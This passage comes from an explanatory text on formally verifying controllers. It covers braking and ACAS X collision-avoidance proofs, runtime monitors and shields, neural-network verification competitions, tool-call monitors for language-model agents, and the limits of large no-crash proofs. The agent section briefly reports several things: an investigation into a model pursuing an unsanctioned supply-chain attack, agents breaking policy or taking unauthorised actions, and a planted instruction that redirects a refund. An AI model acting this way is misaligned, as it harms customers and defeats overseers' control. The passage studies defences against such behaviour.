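For a braking car, the stopping distance minus the distance available, B = v²/(2b) − d, works as a barrier certificate. If the car starts with at least a metre to spare, B is initially at most −1. At the obstacle, d is zero, so B is at least 0. Braking keeps B constant, as the earlier calculation showed. Accelerating makes B rise at the rate v(1 + A/b), which violates the third condition, so the car's controller needs its distance test. Some variants allow B to rise by a limited amount on individual steps, provided that it is no higher after any k steps than before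 them. Control barrier certificates help engineers design a controller by identifying actions that keep the system on the safe side of the barrier.

Failing to find a barrier certificate for a nonlinear system generally doesn't show whether the system is safe, because the engineer may have tried the wrong kind of function.

Reachable-set computation starts from the possible initial conditions and calculates a set containing every state the system could reach. Suppose the car is 30 to 31 m from the obstacle, travelling at 9 to 10 m/s, and may choose any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s² for one second. It covers between 6.5 and 11 m, so it ends 19 to 24.5 m away, at a speed of 4 to 12 m/s. Stopping from 12 m/s takes 14.4 m, so the car can still stop in time from every state in this set. The set also contains states that cannot occur, such as 24.5 m away at 12 m/s, since a car that travelled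 only 6.5 m must have braked throughout. These extra states don't invalidate the safety proof if the set doesn't overlap the forbidden region. If it does overlap, the collision may be an artefact, and the tool has to repeat the calculation with smaller pieces.

A dL proof takes expert labour but leaves parameters as symbols, so engineers can reuse it when they fit better brakes. Computing reachable sets usually requires concrete numbers and a time limit, which suits a check of one vehicle's next few seconds. Barrier certificates are useful when the equations are hard to solve or have many variables, because they avoid dividing the state space into cells, and each added variable would multiply the number of cells.

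### ACAS X

Engineers can also use a proof to examine a controller that was not designed for verification. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners, advises pilots to change or keep their vertical speed when another aircraft comes close. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The designers used an optimisation that weighs this danger against needless alerts, and stored the results in tables. The version called run 13 covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories.

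In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of situations in which a pilot who follows it cannot have a near collision. For the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, their simplest model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The lowest path this allows is a curve followed by a straight line. A more vigorous climb keeps the aircraft above that path, so an intruder is safe if it stays below every danger zone centred on the path. They proved that no near collision follows if ACAS X issues each advisory only within its safe region, then compared the regions with ACAS X's tables, point by point.

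They wrote each region in two forms and proved them equivalent. The first form refers to every moment of the future path and suits the proof. The second consists of inequalities in the current positions and speeds, which a computer can evaluate billions of times. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort involved at hundreds of hours and presents a method for deriving the inequalities automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety theorem over from the first form to the second without proving it again.

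Jeannin and colleagues assumed a three-second delay before the pilot responds and found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of the points. At each one, the advisory in the table was outside its safe region although another advisory would have been inside. The remaining 97.7 per cent cannot all be counted as safe, because they include points where no advisory passed the check.

One counterexample assumes that the pilot responds immediately to the advisory. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate. If neither changed course, they would be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they met. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder passes within 67 feet of its altitude. The team traced the fault largely to inaccurate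 estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the designers then set out to improve.

Many other counterexamples are less alarming, because in the model the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. A longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), therefore also accepts advisories that a later one could still correct. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly and how sharply the pilot manoeuvres. In one of them, both aircraft are descending, the intruder is 300 feet higher and descending faster, and ACAS X advises the pilot to keep descending. No later advisory in the model can then prevent a near collision, but an immediate instruction not to descend could have.

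The paper also reports that the ACAS X designers had independently found a case much like the levelling-off one by simulation, so testing could also find the problem. The comparison was itself a test, though a very thorough one, because the team checked only the points in ACAS X's tables and the system interpolates between them. The team also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. For ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, researchers have replaced such tables with neural networks, which require other methods.

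### Monitors with a verified fallback

Jeannin and colleagues suggested that ACAS X could check each advisory against the safe regions in flight and replace any that fell outside. Checks like this allow engineers to use a controller too complicated to verify. In the Simplex design, the complicated controller runs the system in normal operation, a monitor checks its commands, and a simple verified fallback takes over when a check fails.

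The difficulty is knowing exactly what the monitor should check. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive the conditions from the verified model. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses a flow f at least once every ε seconds, and the proof allows any inflow up to (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level and m is the maximum. With half a litre of room and a one-second cycle, the limit is half a litre per second. If the controller requests more, the monitor rejects the command.

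A second check runs when the next sensor reading arrives. If the level has risen faster than the chosen flow could raise it, perhaps because someone has opened another pipe, the proof no longer applies to this tank. Both checks test a ⟨α⟩ formula, which is true when at least one execution of the model α leads from the old reading to the new one. KeYmaera X reduces this formula to arithmetic that an onboard computer can evaluate, and proves that the reduction is correct.

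The monitor is also software and could contain mistakes. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model down to an executable program and tested the program on robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as the model describes, and the monitors check this as the robot moves.

### The Autoware drives

In October 2026, Ishii's study applied the ModelPlex approach by hand to Autoware, a full driving platform. Autoware's steering and speed control use trigonometric functions and filters that make a direct proof in KeYmaera X difficult, so Ishii proved theorems about a simpler vehicle, adapted from an earlier model of a ground robot. This vehicle heads for one target point and may choose any curvature and acceleration that satisfy two constraints. The steering constraint keeps the target within a narrow band around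 the car's current arc. The speed constraint requires the car either to be at a suitable speed already or to have enough distance to reach one.

The safety theorem states that the vehicle stays within the band and that its speed is in the target range whenever it reaches the target. The theorem also holds for any Autoware drive that starts within the model's initial conditions and whose commands all satisfy the constraints.

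To find out how often they do, Ishii ran 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using a lightweight simulator and AWSIM, which has a physics engine. A script divided the recorded drives into overlapping windows, each lasting until the car reached or missed its first target. This gave roughly 2,700 windows for the lightweight simulator and 2,000 for AWSIM. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

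| Result for a window | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Start did not fit the model | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Constraints held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Constraints held, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Constraints violated, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Constraints violated, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The third row stayed at zero for every pair of tolerances that Ishii tried. The liveness theorem does not guarantee this, since it proves only that *some* run succeeds, so the zeros are evidence about Autoware's own choices. Tightening the position tolerance to 0.05 m reduced the second row to 63.9 and 43.7 per cent, while loosening it to 0.8 m raised it by a few percentage points at most.

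Even at the tolerances in the table, 16 per cent of the windows in one simulator and 23 per cent in the other lay outside the verified model. These percentages exclude seven routes in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no logs because planning or control had failed. The monitoring was done after the drives, so nothing intervened. A fallback that took over at every violation would have interrupted about 7 per cent of the windows in the lightweight simulator and 11 or 12 per cent in AWSIM, which is a lot for a car in traffic. Ishii leaves such enforcement to future work, along with collision avoidance.

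### Shields

A ModelPlex monitor requires a finished proof about a hybrid system. If the model is finite, a computer can work out the permitted actions automatically and produce a shield, a verified component that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation. The computer treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment then makes the worst response that the environment model allows.

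The computer first marks the states that violate the safety property. It then marks every state from which the environment can force a move into a marked state, whatever the controller does. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield permits an action only if every possible response from the environment leads to an unmarked state.

Suppose the shield controls robot A in the one-lane passage, and robot B can enter at any time, even when A is inside. The computer marks (inside, inside) as unsafe. It then marks (inside, waiting), because B might enter before A has left. In each of the other seven states, A has a safe action, though it may only be to wait. The shield lets A enter only in (waiting, done), when B has already crossed.

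An eager controller behind this shield never collides, however badly B behaves. But if both robots have the shield, each waits for the other to finish, and they stand still like the polite robots. If the environment model instead assumes that B always gives way while A is waiting or inside, the shield can let A go first, which removes the standstill but makes the guarantee depend on B giving way.

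To compute a shield for a machine that moves continuously, engineers first divide its states into cells. Samari and colleagues point out that with many such approximations, failing to find a safe controller does not show that none exists, since the approximation may be too coarse. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) instead keeps the motion continuous and directly analyses the game between two aircraft whose pilots decide independently.

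### When no safe action remains

A shield always has an action available if the system starts in an unmarked state and the environment behaves as modelled. Similarly, the braking car can always brake. Neither guarantee helps a system that starts in a state where a violation is already unavoidable. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) notes that no controller can guarantee safety from a state that already violates the requirement, and its model admits only situations in which full braking would still be enough. In the 2016 study of ACAS X, between 11 and 14 billion table points had no advisory that passed the check, even with later corrections. Some of these may be survivable, since the check is conservative, but two aircraft that are head-on and close enough cannot avoid a collision.

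Designers can look for such situations in advance. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues model a drone's mission with an emergency state, from which the drone can no longer recover safely. An automatic solver searches every arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones within set limits for one that makes the mission fail. If it finds none, the mission is safe within those limits.

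A system can also lose its safe actions because the world departs from the model. Suppose the road turns icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s² instead of 5. A monitor can detect at the next reading that the speed has fallen too little, but the fallback is to brake, and stopping from 10 m/s now takes 25 m when the invariant reserved only 10 m. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee a safe fallback only if the departure from the model has a known limit. An engineer who expects ice can put b = 2 into the formula from the start, but the car must then keep much longer gaps on dry roads. Without a known limit, the monitor can only trigger the fallback as early as possible, which may reduce the harm.

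At that point the safety formula gives the controller no guidance, because a gentle bump and a full-speed crash both violate it. To choose the bump, the controller needs a ranking of outcomes like the one in the consequence engine.

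## Verifying controllers that are neural networks or language models

The controllers described so far follow rules that people wrote and can read. A neural network computes its output using thousands or millions of parameters, which are numbers that a training program has adjusted to fit examples. Nothing in the network corresponds to a rule such as "brake if the distance is too short", so a proof cannot start from one. BehaVerify could run its drone's networks on every possible input, but that is impossible when the inputs are continuous measurements such as distance and speed.

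Verifiers therefore check whether the output stays in an allowed set for every input in a given region. For a collision-avoidance network, the region might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and dead ahead, and the allowed set might contain every advisory except "clear of conflict".

### Bounding a small network

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with one input and two neurons:

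y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Each neuron's input is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1, and the sum y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The interval calculation doesn't rule this out because it bounds each neuron as if the two had separate inputs.

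Splitting the region on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y is again between 0 and 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so the true range is 0 to 1 and the property holds.

This procedure is called branch-and-bound. The tool computes bounds, and if they don't show whether the property holds, it splits the region and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found an actual input that violates it. Some tools split the range of an input, as above, while others split on whether a particular neuron outputs zero. If n neurons could each output zero or a nonzero value, there may be up to 2ⁿ cases, and the general problem is NP-complete.

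Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Many tools replace the intervals with straight lines that lie above and below each neuron's function. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

Both lines are functions of the same input x, so the two x terms cancel and the result is the exact maximum, without splitting. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions accumulate from layer to layer, so the best tools combine these lines with branching.

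### ACAS Xu, from Reluplex to 2026

Researchers have tested these methods on the ACAS Xu networks for uncrewed aircraft since 2017. That year, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that verifies networks with ReLU neurons by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise.

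The test set has hardly changed since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the two aircraft and gives a score to each of five possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Of the ten properties, four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

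In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of the 186 questions, and three tools answered them all. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A question counts as "solved" if the tool either proves the property or shows that the network violates it. One entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately avoids branching. It first looks for a violation by following the slope of the network's output, then tries to prove the property from bounds alone. It found 38 of the 47 violations but proved the property in only 54 of the 139 cases where it held.

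Other questions in the competition involve much larger networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Wear prediction for aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Image generators for a driving scene | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 95% |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

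The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The hardest set that Ladner and colleagues report in detail has 60 questions about image classifiers, many of them chosen because a leading tool had needed minutes or had run out of time. The best tool solved 63 per cent of them. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but in some of the questions about it, only a single pixel can vary.

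Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so most verification of image networks concerns robustness, which means that the label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to a small limit. Each proof covers only one picture and the versions of it within that limit.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for SuperSimple. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92 per cent. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The competition had 24 main benchmarks in 2026, up from 16 in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Because the questions change, totals from different years are not directly comparable.

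Verifiers are programs that can have bugs, and some of their answers were wrong. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, one from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate. Agate's author blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs.

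Organisers of neural network verification competitions may miss some false proofs because they usually don't know the right answer. They accept "the property holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, bases this answer on sampling, which its author acknowledges is unsound. The organisers credited it with 204 proved properties and marked only two of its answers wrong. Some benchmarks now contain hidden counterexamples or have known answers, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

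### One output and the whole flight

A correct proof about a network's output may establish little about how the machine it controls behaves. Suppose a network drives each robot at the one-lane passage, and a tool proves that it outputs "wait" for every sensor reading that shows an occupied passage. Two such robots can still enter an empty passage at the same instant and collide, like the eager robots. A network can also violate a property on inputs that never occur in operation, and such a violation does no harm.

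To prove that the robots or aircraft stay safe, a tool must analyse the closed loop, in which each output changes the vehicle's state and the new state becomes the next input. The tool computes reachable sets as for the braking car, but it must first bound the network's outputs over the current set of states. Each new set becomes the network's input region for the next round, so any overestimate in one round enlarges that region.

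*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such problems. One is VerticalCAS, a simplified version of ACAS X that uses nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Every second, the network for the previous advisory issues a new one, and the pilot responds with an acceleration from a short list. At the start, the aircraft is about 130 feet above an intruder and descending towards its altitude. The specification requires a vertical separation of more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds, whatever accelerations the pilot chooses.

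Some tools could not efficiently follow every choice, so the organisers allowed them to assume a fixed habit. The pilot takes either the middle acceleration on the list or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder:

| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
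| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The violations are conclusive, since one bad flight refutes a claim about all pilots. The proofs establish less than the specification requires. Even the second habit may not be the worst overall, because a pilot who accelerates differently now may receive a different advisory a second later.

No controller could have met the specification from the starting states in the last row, so the failure there is not due to the network. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of *g*, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second that accelerates upward at that rate from the start is still only 93 to 98 feet from the intruder's altitude after two seconds.

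Closed-loop tools handle far smaller networks than the tools in the other competition. None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons, and the results were essentially the same as in 2025, apart from some faster running times. CORA, one of the four tools, gave a definite answer on 21 of 23 problem variants, though for one of them, a cart balancing a pole, it did so only after the set of starting states was shrunk. The cart's network makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in a ten-second run, and the computed set of possible states can become looser at each one. On a spacecraft-docking problem, simulations looked stable, but the computed set grew so large that no tool could prove anything about the full set of starting states.

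The way a network is trained can make it easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers for a robot that drives around an obstacle. One was trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and the other on small sets of states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

### Checking the actions of a language-model agent

A language model has billions of parameters, its input is text, and few of the requirements people care about can be expressed as a region of inputs and a set of outputs. Researchers who want guarantees about language-model agents therefore mostly check what the model does instead of verifying the model itself.

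A language-model agent acts through tools. To look up an order or send an email, the model generates a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments in a fixed format. Ordinary software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. A monitor in that software can inspect each call before it takes effect and block it, much as a shield does with a robot's actions.

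*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for such monitors. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, and the user is asked for confirmation if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action or ask the language model to reconsider.

Many requirements depend on what happened earlier. A customer-service agent, for example, must identify a customer before opening an order. Temporal logic can express this with a past operator O, "once", which is true if a condition holds now or held at some earlier moment:

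G (does(open order) → O (customer identified ∧ customer owns order))

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules of this kind. It records every call, every result and the relevant database entries. When the model generates a new call, an automatic solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If so, the system makes the model generate a different one. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. An agent supervised by a second language model opened the order immediately and disclosed its details. Agent-C made the agent identify the customer first.

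The code that evaluates the rules could also be wrong. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their monitor in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and proved that every call the monitor allows satisfies the temporal-logic meaning of the policy. The monitor blocks a call if it cannot evaluate a condition, for example because a record is missing. The proof assumes that the monitor receives accurate information about the outside world and that no important call bypasses it. Neither assumption concerns the language model, so the proof holds for any model.

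Suppose a language model drives each of the passage robots and can call three tools: reserve, enter and release. The reservation service never lets two robots hold the passage at once, and the monitor blocks "enter" unless the robot holds the reservation. If a robot can release its reservation only after leaving, the two never meet inside, whatever text the models generate. But if A's model reserves the passage and never enters, B waits for ever. A monitor can enforce a safety property by blocking calls, but it cannot make a model do something the model never attempts.

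### What enforcement costs

The three systems reduced the violations they were designed to catch to zero or near it, with very different effects on useful work:

| System and test | Violations, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | up to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% of safe tasks |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% → 0% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
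| Agent-C, GPT-5 | 16.3% → 0% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| LeanGuard, customer service | at least 33 forbidden calls → none | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, direct attacks on the agent | 57.9% → 5.9% of attacks succeed | 53.1% → 12.5% of harmless tasks |

Part of Agent-C's gain arises because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. An unrestricted agent that gets a customer's refund through by breaking a rule therefore gets no credit for that task.

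Blocking a forbidden action can also help the agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which such an action would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), by contrast, found a persistent gap between safety and capability when a verifier blocks actions and the agent has to revise its plan. The effect of blocking depends largely on whether the agent can recover. In the customer-service tests, Sankar and colleagues found that success fell to 68.9 per cent when the monitor only refused a call, but was 70.9 per cent when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

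The last row of the table shows why the violation figures should not be read alone. In that test, the agent was allowed to read records but not to change anything, and most attacks and most legitimate requests failed. In the telecom part of the test, where harmless tasks required no changes, their success rate stayed the same.

Most monitors also check only one call ahead. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that their guarantees cover one step or a short horizon, and that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely. Suppose a shop allows one change per order. A monitor enforcing this rule would let the agent change the wrong item, then block the correction. The shields for finite models avoid such situations, but they require a model of the environment, which nobody has for a shop's customers.

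### Where the predicates come from

Each rule depends on predicates, the yes-or-no conditions that link its formula to the world. Some are easy to compute, such as whether a customer owns an order, which the monitor can look up in the database. For a customer's consent, LeanGuard accepts only a confirmation that the customer gave on a trusted screen for that exact action, and each confirmation can be used only once. The monitor ignores any text from the model stating that the customer agreed.

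Other predicates replace a broad idea with something a program can test. To keep the household robot from pouring water onto a laptop, AgentSpec uses the rule "stop if the target is not a wettable object", where "wettable" means that the target is on a list of items such as houseplants. This rule prevented 96 hazardous scenarios, but it would also stop the robot from watering a plant that isn't on the list.

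A small difference between a policy and the predicate that encodes it can matter. One shop policy in Agent-C's tests requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The published predicate accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" without checking whose card it is, though the refund tool may make that check. Sankar and colleagues illustrate LeanGuard with an attack of this type, in which a planted instruction makes the agent use a gift card that is not on the customer's account.

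Wang and colleagues also used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to write the rules. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky programs in one test. Some covered only the examples in its instructions, so a rule protecting important system files missed files that the examples had not named. Others were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring that o1 wrote when given the vague instruction to avoid pouring liquids with unsafe results. o1 also failed to identify heating a kettle full of wine as dangerous.

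LeanGuard's results show roughly how much of a policy gets left out. Its 45 rules cover only the parts of the customer-service policies that a monitor can enforce on tool calls. No call that broke those rules took effect, but a language model that checked the agents against the original English policies flagged a violation in 6.5 per cent of conversations, down from 9.7 per cent without the monitor. These rates are approximate because the model makes mistakes.

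Privacy rules are harder still. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) considers an assistant that can read a calendar and send emails. One rule is that no email may contain information private to someone other than its recipient. The rule is logically simple, but something has to label each piece of information as private or not while the agent is running. A cruder rule that forbids sending any email after reading the calendar needs no labels, but it blocks many harmless messages.

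Free text creates the same difficulty. In *MENTOR* (2026), which also uses temporal logic, a predicate can directly compare the origin and destination of a requested journey, but text returned by a tool must first be sorted under labels defined by the policy's author. *Sapien* (2026) lets authors write some conditions in ordinary English, and a language model decides whether each one holds. The order of the calls can still be checked exactly, but a rule that uses such a condition is only as reliable as the model's answer.

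When AgentSpec prompts an agent's own model to reconsider an action, the model still chooses what to do next, so the safeguard works only if the model acts on its own judgement. Models sometimes take unauthorised actions. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on). To avoid depending on the agent's restraint, a monitor can ask for the model's judgement on a call and block the call itself if the model judges against it.

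## What a proof assumes about the software, the world and the computation

Every verified controller depends on conditions like those behind LeanGuard's proof. The model the tool checked must match the code that runs, the hardware and sensors must behave as the model describes, and people and other machines must stay within the range it allows. A large software project from October 2026 is a useful example because its theorems depend on a long list of conditions even though it involves no motors, sensors or neural networks.

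### No crashes in 123 libraries

Fuzzing tests software by automatically feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, the shared code that other programs rely on. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to some of the library's functions. If the test finds no crash, that shows only that the inputs it tried didn't cause one.

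Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, which specialises in formal methods, turned fuzz tests into theorems. The AI model Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB. On these inputs, it never crashes, makes a memory-safety error such as reading past the end of a buffer, or fails an assertion, which is a check written into the code.

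A file just under the limit has about 512 million bits, so there are roughly 2 to the power of 512 million such files, too many to test them all. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) and took a few weeks. Anthropic says that formal verification has historically required years of expert effort.

The theorems have these limits:

| What the theorems cover | What they leave out |
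|---|---|
| 239 test entry points | Functions that those tests never call |
| Code compiled for a model of RISC-V processors | The same libraries compiled for other processors |
| One thread | Two threads that change the same data at once |
| Inputs under 64 MB and a fixed amount of memory | Larger inputs and other memory limits |
| Crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers |

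The processor limit matters in practice. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. They also link the libraries to glibc, a larger and more complicated set of basic functions than musl, which the proofs use.

The last row of the table matters even more. A library that turned every picture upside down would satisfy the no-crash property unless an assertion checked for it. A program for the eager robots at the one-lane passage would satisfy it too, because software can run without error while it drives two robots into each other.

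Claude found and patched bugs during the project. Where it changed a library, the theorem applies to the patched code and not to older copies. Claude failed to verify some entry points, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those. The 123 libraries are therefore the ones where verification succeeded, not a random sample of open-source code.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the property they proved instead of describing software as "formally verified". A bug report is easy to check by running the program on the reported input, but a claim about all inputs depends on the definitions and models behind it, and a mistake in any of them can make the proof worthless.

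### Matching the model to the running code

The gap between model and code is widest when someone writes the model separately. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had the AI model Opus 5.5 describe a software toolkit in Lean. This led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order of parallel steps. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the bug reports but point out that such an exercise does not prove the code correct. If the description omits something the code does, a proof about the description will not cover it, just as the one-at-a-time model of the eager robots leaves out their collision.

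Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of this problem by proving properties of the compiled program, the instructions that the processor executes, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the proof. Keles adds that one model of a processor can serve programs in many languages, whereas proofs about source code need a model of each language. People still have to trust the models of the processor and Linux.

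This approach ties each proof to a particular kind of processor, and the proofs are much harder for some kinds than for others. The security companies Zellic and V12 worked on x86, where glibc compares strings during start-up using a routine it selects for the exact processor. The one they had to analyse has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. Their first published theorem about a complete run, from launch to exit, allows the program to get stuck or crash during start-up. Only runs that reach the program's own code must end as specified.

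In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof about the encrypted messaging service Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. One trusted line for every 250 checked by the computer is a good ratio, but 26,000 lines is still the length of several books. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the theorems cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library.

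Announcements can obscure the limits of what a proof covers. In October 2025, the company Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026) later explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had achieved strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

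A model and its code can also differ in their arithmetic. Proofs about motion and neural networks often use real numbers, while computers round. In real arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 1, but a computer using the standard 64-bit format gets 0 because it cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers conclusions about AI models irrelevant if they ignore this difference. That objection is fair for proofs about a network whose advisory changes when two scores differ in the last decimal place, but it goes too far for a braking proof with centimetres to spare, since an engineer can add a margin larger than any rounding error.

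### Hardware, sensors and other actors

Even a proof about machine instructions depends on assumptions about the machine. According to Leip, the x86 theorem assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's development machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. A faulty memory chip or a second program with permission to alter the first would violate the last assumption.

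Robots also have sensors, which fail more often than processors. If each passage robot checks its sensor ten times a second and one reading in a million is wrong, each robot gets a wrong reading about every 28 hours. Most of these do no harm, but one that shows an occupied passage as empty can cause a collision. If engineers add such errors to the environment model, "the robots are never inside together" becomes false, and the engineers have to prove an upper limit on the probability of a collision instead.

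That limit depends on measured failure rates and on an assumption about how failures combine. Two independent sensors that each fail once in a million readings would fail together once in a trillion. If fog blinds both, they fail together much more often. The mathematics is the same in either case, and only experience with real sensors in fog can show which figure applies.

People and other machines can also behave in ways the model doesn't cover. The car in the braking example reserved an extra 3.2 metres for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second. A person running at 4 metres per second can cover 8.6 metres in the same time, so the reserve is more than 5 metres too short. The designer can assume a higher speed, but the car must then leave larger gaps around everyone who walks. Assuming nothing about the other party is safest, but it can leave a robot waiting forever, as the shielded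 passage robots do.

Attackers look for weaknesses in the parts of a system that the model leaves out. In April 2026, the KelpDAO bridge, a system for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, lost $292 million. According to the verification company Runtime Verification, every audited component on the blockchain did what its specification required, and the attack succeeded in the operational systems around them. A proof is stronger than an audit, but a proof about the same components would also have left out those systems.

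Steve Omohundro, a leading advocate of formal methods for AI safety, accepts that security proofs need a model of the adversary. A proof about the software is enough if an attacker can act only through the system's digital inputs, but it has to include the physical device if the attacker can open the case and probe the chips. Proofs that include the device are far beyond common practice.

### What no algorithm can decide

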